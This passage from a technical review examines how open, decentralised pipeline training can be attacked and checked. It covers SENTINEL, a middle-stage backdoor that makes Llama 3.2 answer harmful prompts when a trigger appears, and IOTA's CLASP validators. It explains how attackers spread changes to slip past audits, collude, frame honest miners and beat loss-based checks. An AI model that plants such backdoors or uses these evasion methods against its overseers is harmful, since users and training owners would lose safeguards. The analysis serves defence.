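For a more realistic test, the researchers used a system called SWARM. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for cheap, unreliable machines with slow connections. Each stage is a pool of workers with the same parameters, and batches follow no fixed pipeline through the stages. Processes called trainers send each small batch to an available worker at one stage, collect the result and pass it to a worker at the next. Faster workers receive more batches. If a worker fails, the trainer sends its batch to another worker in the same pool.

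Ryabinin and colleagues designed the pools to survive crashes, which they do as long as each stage has at least one active worker. The pools don't protect against false values.

Trainers already receive every activation and activation gradient, so Dolatabadi and colleagues used the trainers as verifiers. They rented 128 separate cloud machines as workers and ran 32 trainers on four more. Each trainer kept its own moving averages, which it updated from the outputs of whichever workers it used. The trainers shared violation counts and bans through a distributed hash table, a directory spread over the participating machines.

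Three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious. Their attacks disrupted training when SENTINEL was off, but with it on, training ran for the full 2,500 steps without diverging. SENTINEL flagged no honest workers, but it caught only 75% of the attackers when all of them attacked gradients, and 67% when some attacked activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the misses to weak attacks that did little harm.

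Random routing makes an undetected attacker more dangerous. In a fixed grid, its false activations go down one pipeline, but in SWARM, different trainers use the same attacking worker, so it can corrupt all their moving averages. The trainers may then flag every honest worker at that stage.

Routing also allows a check that the experiment didn't use. A trainer still has the input to any suspicious result, so it could send that input to a second worker at the same stage. If both workers were honest, their outputs would match apart from rounding. This check would protect honest workers from false accusations and repeat work only after an alarm, but it wouldn't help with attacks that raise no alarm.

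The assumption that workers at a stage hold the same parameters can also fail in open networks. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes Node-0, an earlier open run in which workers often dropped out while their peers were averaging gradients. Some workers ended up with different weights from others at the same stage. Honest workers' outputs would then vary more, which would either cause false alarms or widen the thresholds.

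### Machines that the owner must trust

The verifiers need little hardware. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each costs 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker that holds part of a four-billion-parameter model. At those prices, 32 verifiers would add about 3% to the cost of 128 workers. But all messages pass through the verifiers, so a malicious one could falsify any message it handles. The method therefore works only if the owner of the run controls them.

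That was not part of SWARM's original design, where the trainers run on the participants' own machines. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, a test run in September 2026 stopped sending activations through central trainers. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes the current system, in which workers send activations directly to a worker at the next stage. SENTINEL as published could not run in such a network, because no central trainer handles the activations.

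The owner must also supply honest workers for the end stages. In the 128-worker grid, that takes 24 workers, or 19%. The 1.2-billion-parameter model had only eight stages, so the end stages took a larger share, 24 of its 64 workers.

The honest warm-up can also lengthen training. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest starting with a single trusted pipeline and adding seven public ones once training has stabilised. If the batch size stays the same, each step takes about eight times as long on one pipeline as on eight. A 1,000-step warm-up would then take up two thirds of the total time of a 5,000-step run, and just over a fifth for a 30,000-step run. In the experiments, all the replicas were available and honest from the start.

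These requirements matter when comparing SENTINEL with the duplicated layers that Lu and colleagues proposed. In a conceptual comparison, Dolatabadi and colleagues list a throughput of 12,966 tokens a second for SENTINEL and 6,483 for duplication. They assume that half the workers only repeat the other half's work, and they assign duplication a perfect detection score without running it.

An honest repetition of the backward pass would reveal reversed gradient signs at once, but SENTINEL let them through for the rest of the run.

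## A backdoor inserted from one middle stage

The attacks in the SENTINEL experiments all aimed to make the model worse, which a run's owner can often see in the loss. In April 2026, Ersoy and colleagues showed that a worker in the middle of a pipeline can plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the loss stays almost unchanged. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The researchers studied post-training, the further training that adapts a pretrained language model to a task or teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

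### An attacker who never sees the text

Backdoor attackers usually poison the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, and the model learns the pairing through ordinary training. An attacker who controls only a middle stage can't add examples or change the correct answers, because the text enters at the first stage and the last stage compares the model's output with the answers. The middle stage receives only activations and activation gradients.

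The attacker controls its own stage's parameters and knows the weights of the model the run starts from. *Backdoor in the Middle*, Gensyn's own account of its work, calls this knowledge realistic because owners don't hand proprietary models to outside participants for training. The attacker must also know which stage it will hold, though Gensyn suggests it could otherwise prepare for every possible position.

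Ersoy and colleagues wanted the model to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Before the real run, the attacker trained a private copy of the starting model on poisoned data. It trained only the layers of its future stage and kept the rest fixed, so that the change would work with the layers held by honest workers. During the real run, it gradually added the prepared change to its own parameters. This is a false weight update like the one in the earlier two-stage example, but with values chosen to insert the backdoor.

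The loss is a poor way to detect the backdoor because it measures performance on the owner's text, where the trigger doesn't appear. A large enough change can still raise it. The validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) jumped when Ersoy and colleagues inserted the whole change at the start, but spreading the change out didn't noticeably hurt fine-tuning performance.

### Safe answers with and without the trigger

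The experiment used a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, split into four stages, with the attacker at the second. Fine-tuning on finance data ran for 750 steps of 128 examples each. Another model, Llama Guard 3, then classified the answers to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe.

The attacked model gave safe answers 80% of the time without the trigger and 6% of the time with it. The model trained without an attacker also gave unsafe answers about 20% of the time, so an owner who tested both models without the trigger would have seen little difference. The 94% success rate probably includes many prompts that the model would have answered unsafely anyway, and the trigger added about 74 percentage points.

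Gensyn attributes the 20% to the fine-tuning, which partly undid the model's earlier safety training. An owner might therefore add another round of safety training at the end. Ersoy and colleagues tried this, and the trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts. The same training erased the backdoor they had inserted all at once. One possible reason is that they inserted that backdoor at the start, so honest fine-tuning had longer to weaken it, but they didn't test this.

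The safety training was fairly mild, lasting 500 steps at a tenth of the learning rate used for the finance data. Longer or stronger training might remove more of the backdoor, but it might also undo some of what the model had learned about finance.

### Earlier backdoors in the middle layers

Ersoy and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism. Researchers had already studied a similar division in split learning, where a client keeps private data and part of a network, and a server trains the rest. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two attacks by the server and found split learning highly resistant to both.

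Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Dullahan*. Their server held only the middle layers of an image classifier, while the client kept the first and last layers, the images and the labels. The attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with the trigger, depending on the network and dataset, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.2 percentage points. However, the server needed its own collection of similar images, about a tenth the size of the client's.

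So the idea of a backdoor in the middle layers predates Ersoy and colleagues, who extended it to a language model and to an attacker who controls one of several stages. The server in Pu and colleagues' attack behaved honestly during training and altered its layers only afterward. No check on messages or losses during training could have caught it. An owner therefore has to check both the work each worker does during training and the parameters it hands over at the end.

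### A spoiled run and an altered product

The reversed signs and random noise that Lu and colleagues tested mostly ruined the model. Such an attack wastes the participants' time and computing power, but the owner can see that something went wrong, return to a saved copy and try again. An owner who doesn't notice a backdoor may release the model, harming the people who use it.

Statistical checks at stage boundaries might detect the altered stage if its activations on ordinary text changed enough, but nobody appears to have tried this. Ersoy and colleagues' setup has only one worker per stage, so SENTINEL's moving average would shift along with a gradual change.

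Ersoy and colleagues tracked the loss and tried safety training, but didn't test a dedicated defence. Gensyn lists countermeasures as future work. Comparing copies of the stage, recomputing its updates or testing the finished model could in principle do better.

### Other copies of the same stage

Suppose eight workers each hold a copy of the second stage, as in the SENTINEL experiments, and all apply the same averaged gradient. Their parameters should then be equal after every update. If one worker adds even a small prepared change to its copy, that copy no longer matches the other seven.

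The attacker could keep a clean copy to show when asked. But the owner can also compare the final copies from all eight workers and take the median of each parameter, which would equal the value in the seven matching copies.

As with the duplicate owners in hybrid sharding, the comparison can't detect a change that the attacker makes to its own weight gradient before averaging. Detecting that change requires a robust rule for combining the gradients or a second computation of the attacker's share. ZeRO has a similar gap because each part of the stage has only one owner, although an attacker would own only one part.

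### Repeating the update

Recomputation works even with one worker per stage. An auditor who has the stage's old parameters, its optimiser data and the messages it received can work out what the new parameters should be. In a four-stage pipeline, this takes about a quarter of the work of a full training step, provided the neighbouring stages reported their messages honestly. The copied layers that Lu and colleagues proposed could also be used to check the new parameters, but only if the next stage updates its copy independently.

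*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit of this kind for a trainer who runs the whole model. The auditor repeats a training step from the previous saved weights and measures the distance between its result and the trainer's. Honest runs also differ slightly, so the auditor uses repeated honest runs to set the threshold. The auditor normally recomputes only the final layers, which the researchers found especially sensitive to poisoned data, and this reduces the work by up to 70%.

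That shortcut would miss a change to the second of four stages. At the step where the attacker makes the change, the final layers have already received correct activations, so their update is correct. At the next step, the auditor starts from saved weights that include the altered stage, so the final layers match again. To catch the change, the auditor would have to include more layers, working backwards from the end as far as the second stage.

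Auditing every step is expensive, so an owner may check a random sample. Suppose the owner recomputes 10% of steps and an audit catches a false update nine times out of ten. A single insertion then has a 9% chance of being caught. If the attacker divides the change into ten insertions, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{10} \approx 0.61.$$

Spreading the change out makes it less visible in the loss but gives the auditor more chances to find it. The attacker could make each portion small enough to stay within the auditor's tolerance, but if each update may deviate by at most $\varepsilon$, the insertions over 750 steps can add up to no more than $750\varepsilon$. Whether that is enough for a backdoor depends on how closely honest recomputations agree.

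### Looking for the trigger

The owner can also test the assembled model. An ordinary safety test would have shown nothing unusual in Ersoy and colleagues' model, which behaved like the clean one until the trigger appeared, so the owner would have to search for the trigger.

One could search for a single-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary. Testing each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens with ten harmful prompts takes about 1.28 million answers. That is feasible for a model of this size, and a rate of 94% unsafe answers should stand out against 20%. But there are about 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers.

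In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried such searches on a few hundred models they had backdoored, including one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Scanning single tokens usually gave the planted trigger a high score, but many other tokens also made the models comply with harmful requests. Two methods that optimise a prompt step by step found these accidental triggers but never the planted one. A method that also measures how sharply each token affects the weights behind refusals recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

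An owner who only needs to decide whether to release the model may not need to find the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues say it was easy to tell that something was odd about their models, partly because the models had become easier to jailbreak in general. However, they made their backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and a change confined to one stage may leave different signs. They also assume that the defender knows what behaviour to look for, but a search for unsafe answers wouldn't find a backdoor that makes the model write faulty code.

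### Defences published since April 2026

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a defence tested against this attack. The closest recent work protects training in which every participant has a complete model.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of later honest updates to gradually remove a backdoor. The owner assigns each training step to one trainer from a large group, audits 10% of the steps and picks trainers less often after catching them. In a simulation with a small image classifier and half of the 100 trainers malicious, the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time with honest updates alone. Adding audits reduced this to 7.2%, but the audits were also simulated, with an assumed detection rate of 90%.

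A pipeline with one worker per stage lacks the rotation that makes this work. The attacker is the only worker that updates its stage, so no honest worker takes over those parameters. The owner could move workers between stages during the run, but the stage's new worker would start from the altered parameters and have to train them long enough to remove the backdoor.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes a defence for networks whose members exchange adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a shared model. Each recipient prompts the model with the adapter applied, and the recipients vote on whether to accept it. In tests with 16 participants and one attacker, this cut the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%.

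A recipient can run this test because an adapter and the shared model together can answer a prompt, which a single pipeline stage can't do alone. The owner could run similar tests on the assembled model, but Biswas and colleagues look for a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, so their tests would need changes to detect unsafe compliance.

### Post-training and pre-training

Ersoy and colleagues say their attack works regardless of what the run is teaching the model. The attacker prepared its change without the finance data, which supports the claim, but the experiment fine-tuned on only one subject, so it doesn't show that the attack works on others. The attacker also held one of only four stages. In a pipeline with 16 or more, a single stage would contain a much smaller part of the model, and the experiment doesn't show whether controlling that part would be enough. Gensyn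 says the researchers haven't yet extended the attack to post-training that updates only adapters.

The experiment doesn't cover pre-training, which is a different problem for the attacker. The prepared change was designed to work with the other stages as they were at the start, and fine-tuning at a low learning rate probably kept them fairly close to that state. A new model starts from random weights, which have no useful behaviour to alter, and the other stages then change enormously. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the related point that when attackers try to collect a model's stages one at a time early in training, the weights change so much that stolen ones are soon out of date.

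An attacker might do better near the end of pre-training, when the weights change more slowly, or might prepare new changes as the run progresses. Either way, the backdoor would also have to survive post-training, which can be far longer than the 500 steps of safety training in this experiment.

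## Open training networks that split a model among volunteers: IOTA and Agora

In an open training network, anyone with a suitable GPU can apply to hold one stage of a model. Some networks pay for the work, so a participant may send false results just to save computing power. The owner can't assume that participants are honest, or even know who they are.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, reviewed the defences available to such networks and found that Byzantine-tolerant methods for training without a central server now ran with little overhead, but "do not generalize to sharded training", in which each participant holds only part of the model. Short proofs of correct computation would solve the problem, but none were practical for large models.

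As an alternative, Long suggests that each participant deposit money as a stake. A checker repeats a small share of the work, and anyone caught with a wrong result loses the stake. If faking a step saves $1 and the checker repeats one step in 100, a stake above $100 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Deposits won't stop a saboteur who is willing to lose the money. Long sees some value in this limitation, since outsiders could pay to derail a dangerous run.

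### IOTA's validators

The company Macrocosmos designed IOTA for Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and some preliminary experiments. Each participant, called a miner, holds a group of the model's layers, and a central orchestrator directs the work. Miners earn a fixed amount for every backward pass.

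To check the miners, a validator picks one at random, repeats part of its forward and backward work, and compares its results with the miner's by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Miners don't know when a validator is checking them. The validator isn't a neighbouring stage, so two adjacent miners can't collude to hide an error, as they could in the design of Lu and colleagues.

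But cosine similarity ignores length, so a correct activation multiplied by ten would still score 1. A threshold of 0.99 would also accept an error at right angles to the true activation and 14% as long. Quinque and colleagues don't give a threshold or mention a separate check on length.

IOTA also duplicates the work of averaging weights among miners that hold the same layers. It splits the weights into one portion for each pair of miners, and both miners in a pair average their portion independently. With 50 miners there are 1,225 portions, and each miner shares one with every other miner. If ten miners return false averages, each of them disagrees with 40 honest miners, while an honest miner disagrees with only ten.

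This catches false averaging but not a miner submitting altered weights, because both members of each pair include those weights and get the same answer. Quinque and colleagues note that IOTA could limit the damage by replacing the plain average with an outlier-robust rule.

### Average losses along random paths

Validators repeat only part of the work. Quinque and colleagues propose a second method, CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways), that could draw on every training sample. The orchestrator sends each sample through a randomly chosen miner in every layer and records the path and the final loss. A validator then works out an average loss for each miner,

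$$a_i = \frac{L_{i,1} + L_{i,2} + \cdots + L_{i,n}}{n},$$

in which $L_{i,1}$ to $L_{i,n}$ are the losses on the $n$ samples that went through miner $i$. A miner that often spoils activations should have an unusually high average.

The only test was a simulation without a neural network. Quinque and colleagues drew losses at random for five layers of five miners, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. They raised both figures by 10% whenever a path included a bad miner. The bad miners stood out clearly, and honest miners in the same layers had lower scores than the rest.

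With one bad miner, the expected averages explain this pattern:

- The bad miner's average is 4.95.
- Honest miners in its layer average 4.50, because a path that includes one of them can't include the bad miner.
- Miners in the other four layers average 4.59, because a fifth of their paths include the bad miner.

CLASP was not part of IOTA's initial release. Quinque and colleagues called it an active area of research and planned to add it to the payment system once the network was stable.

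### How many paths it takes

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the loss from path to path, and let $e$ be the amount that a bad miner adds. The average over $n$ paths has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For the bad miner's average to rise by three standard errors, $n$ must be about

$$n = 9\left(\frac{s}{e}\right)^2.$$

| Added loss | $(s/e)^2$ | Paths needed through the miner |
|---|---|---|
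| 0.45, as in the simulation | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.2, equal to $s$ | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01, or $s/20$ | 400 | 3,600 |

The simulation therefore tested a very easy case. Quinque and colleagues expect real bad miners to raise the loss by more than 10%, which is plausible for a miner that sends random numbers. A careful attacker would add much less. A miner could also add 0.2 to only one path in 20, which lowers its average effect to 0.01.

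A layer with five miners needs 18,000 samples to give each miner 3,600 paths, which is a small number for a pretraining run. But the loss falls as training proceeds, so validators have to compare miners over the same period. They also need a threshold that suits the size of the network. At three standard errors, each check of 24 honest miners has about a 3% chance of flagging at least one.

### Fixed routes and false accusations

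This method requires random routing. Suppose the 25 miners formed five fixed pipelines and one miner added 0.45 to every loss. All five miners in its pipeline would have an average of 4.95, and no amount of data would show which one was responsible. More generally, the method cannot distinguish between two miners that always appear on the same paths.

Colluding miners can recreate some of this confusion under random routing. If a miner in layer 1 and another in layer 2 misbehave only when both are on the path, each misbehaves on only a fifth of its samples. Each miner's average then rises by 0.09 instead of 0.45, and finding either miner takes about 25 times as many paths. Validators could compare pairs of miners instead, but each pair shares only one path in 25.

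Attackers can also frame an honest miner. Suppose two miners in layer 2 falsify only the samples that come from one honest miner in layer 1. Two fifths of the victim's samples go to the attackers, so its average rises by 0.18. Only a fifth of each attacker's samples come from the victim, so the attackers' averages rise by 0.09, which leaves the victim with the worst record in the network.

Quinque and colleagues assume that miners in different layers don't coordinate, partly because each sees only activations from adjacent layers. But miners can exchange messages outside the network, and one person may control several of them. If every miner in a layer adds the same error, every path passes through one of them, so no miner's average stands out.

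The method also relies on accurate losses, which miners in the last layer compute. A dishonest miner there could report high losses for its competitors' samples. Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or having miners submit compressed predictions so that validators can recompute the loss.

### Errors that leave the loss unchanged

CLASP can't detect a miner whose errors don't affect the loss on the sample it is processing. A miner might pass on a correct activation, then send back a false activation gradient after the last layer has computed the loss. The damage appears later, in the weights of miners in earlier layers, and averaging spreads it to their peers.

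The backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues would also escape detection, because the altered stage behaved almost normally on text without the trigger. In both cases $e$ is close to zero, so the number of paths needed becomes impractically large. A validator could catch the false gradient by repeating the backward pass, and the backdoor by also repeating the weight update.

### Who ran each part of Pluralis-8B

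Pluralis, the company behind SENTINEL, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in the Node-0 run of September 2025, then built Agora, the system used for Pluralis-8B. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that the Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days from 14 May 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens.

They call the run permissionless because outsiders could join without an invitation, but acknowledge that it wasn't decentralised. It had room for about 60 outside workers at a time, all holding middle stages.

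| Part of the run | Operator |
|---|---|
| First stage | 8 Pluralis workers |
| Each of five middle stages | 4 Pluralis workers and about 12 outside workers |
| Last stage | 16 Pluralis workers |
| Computing the averages of the weights | Pluralis workers only |
| Admission, monitoring and saved copies of the model | Pluralis |

Pluralis therefore met one of SENTINEL's requirements, honest workers in the first and last stages. It couldn't guarantee an honest majority in the middle stages, where outsiders held three quarters of the places.

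Trainers carried each sample from stage to stage, as in SWARM. Snewin explains that Node-0's trainers favoured workers that had returned earlier batches quickly and put new workers at the bottom of the queue. In Pluralis-8B, a trainer chose the worker with the least accumulated work, adjusted for its speed, and used the same worker for the backward pass.

These rules are meant to keep the GPUs busy. The paths they produce vary, so Pluralis could in principle analyse the losses as CLASP does. But workers of similar speed might share paths more often than they would by chance, and the analysis would have to correct for that.

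### A plain average on trusted machines

Node-0 averaged gradients within each stage at every step and a portion of the weights every five steps. Pluralis-8B did not average gradients. Each worker updated its own copy of the stage, and every 20 steps the workers at a stage averaged 5% of their weights, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. Between averages, the copies drifted apart, so an exact comparison of their weights or outputs would have flagged honest workers.

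The average was weighted by the number of samples each worker had processed. In the published algorithm, workers count their own samples, so a worker with altered software could exaggerate its count. If 15 workers report 100 samples each and one falsely claims 1,500, its weights make up half the average.

Even without exaggerating the values it submits, one worker can have a large effect over time. Suppose one of 16 equally weighted workers always submits the same target values. Each round moves the average a sixteenth of the remaining distance towards them, provided the honest workers' training doesn't move it back. The average gets halfway there in 11 rounds, or 4,400 steps, about two and a half days at the speed of this run.

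Pluralis's own workers save the copies of the model, so an outside worker's private changes can't enter a saved copy directly. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to get the changes through the averages or influence training by sending false messages. The attacker also can't choose a stage, because Pluralis assigns newcomers to whichever stage needs capacity.

Pluralis could make the averaging more robust, without trusting anyone new, by taking the median of the workers' weights. This requires a machine to receive each worker's weights separately, which Pluralis's own machines do but the reduce-scatter in Llama 3's training does not allow. The weights arrive in two-megabyte chunks, so a machine would need only about 32 megabytes to hold matching chunks from 16 workers. A median tolerates up to seven false copies out of 16, but outsiders hold 12. It also would not protect against false activations.

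### Checks on software and identity

The integrity checks that Avraham and colleagues describe mostly verify a worker's identity and software. Before admitting a worker, a service called the Authorizer checks that the worker has an unmodified copy of the program. It then issues a signed credential, which other workers verify before they connect. Credentials expire, so Pluralis can remove a participant by refusing to renew its credential.

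A monitoring service compares the workers present with the admission records and accepts training reports only from trainers with valid signatures. Workers also shut themselves down if their gradients contain invalid values or if they fail two of three averaging rounds in a row.

Avraham and colleagues say that the software check protects the run from participants who would corrupt gradients or poison the model. During the run, the Authorizer rejected some clients as outdated or modified, but these and several other causes together made up less than 0.5% of rejections. A worker with genuine software and a faulty GPU would pass the check and still return wrong numbers, as would an attacker who found a way to alter the program after admission or to imitate an unmodified copy.

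Snewin described the similar check in Node-0 as "a weak form of verification" and expected Pluralis to add Byzantine-tolerant optimisation and checks on each stage's work. In May 2026, two months after Pluralis Research published SENTINEL, its *Overview* still listed defence against adversarial participants as "not yet implemented".

### What Pluralis measured

The published tests of Agora concern workers that disappear. In one, engineers disconnected up to five outside workers while those workers were sending their weights, and the remaining workers completed more than 90% of the exchange. During the public run, 669 workers joined and 607 left, counting repeat visits. The loss rose around step 40,000, when many outside workers left at once, and recovered within a few thousand steps. These results don't show how training would respond to workers that stayed and sent false values.

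Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B's training loss closely followed that of a comparable run on a conventional cluster. This makes a large, sustained attack unlikely during the first 27,000 steps, after which the conventional run stopped. Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000 steps, and the comparison doesn't cover the later ones. It also can't rule out a backdoor at any point in training.

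In September 2026, Pluralis tested a revised system by training a 13-billion-parameter model. Workers now choose the next worker themselves, again based on load. They average 5% of their weights every five steps, so each weight is averaged once every 100 steps. Pluralis also moved the records that coordinate the run to a central service on its own machines, and every worker signs the records it writes there.

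The last stage in this system reports each sample's loss to the first-stage worker that started it. Recording each sample's path as well would supply the data that CLASP needs. But trainers no longer see the whole path, so the workers under suspicion would have to record it themselves, and a dishonest one could name the wrong neighbour.
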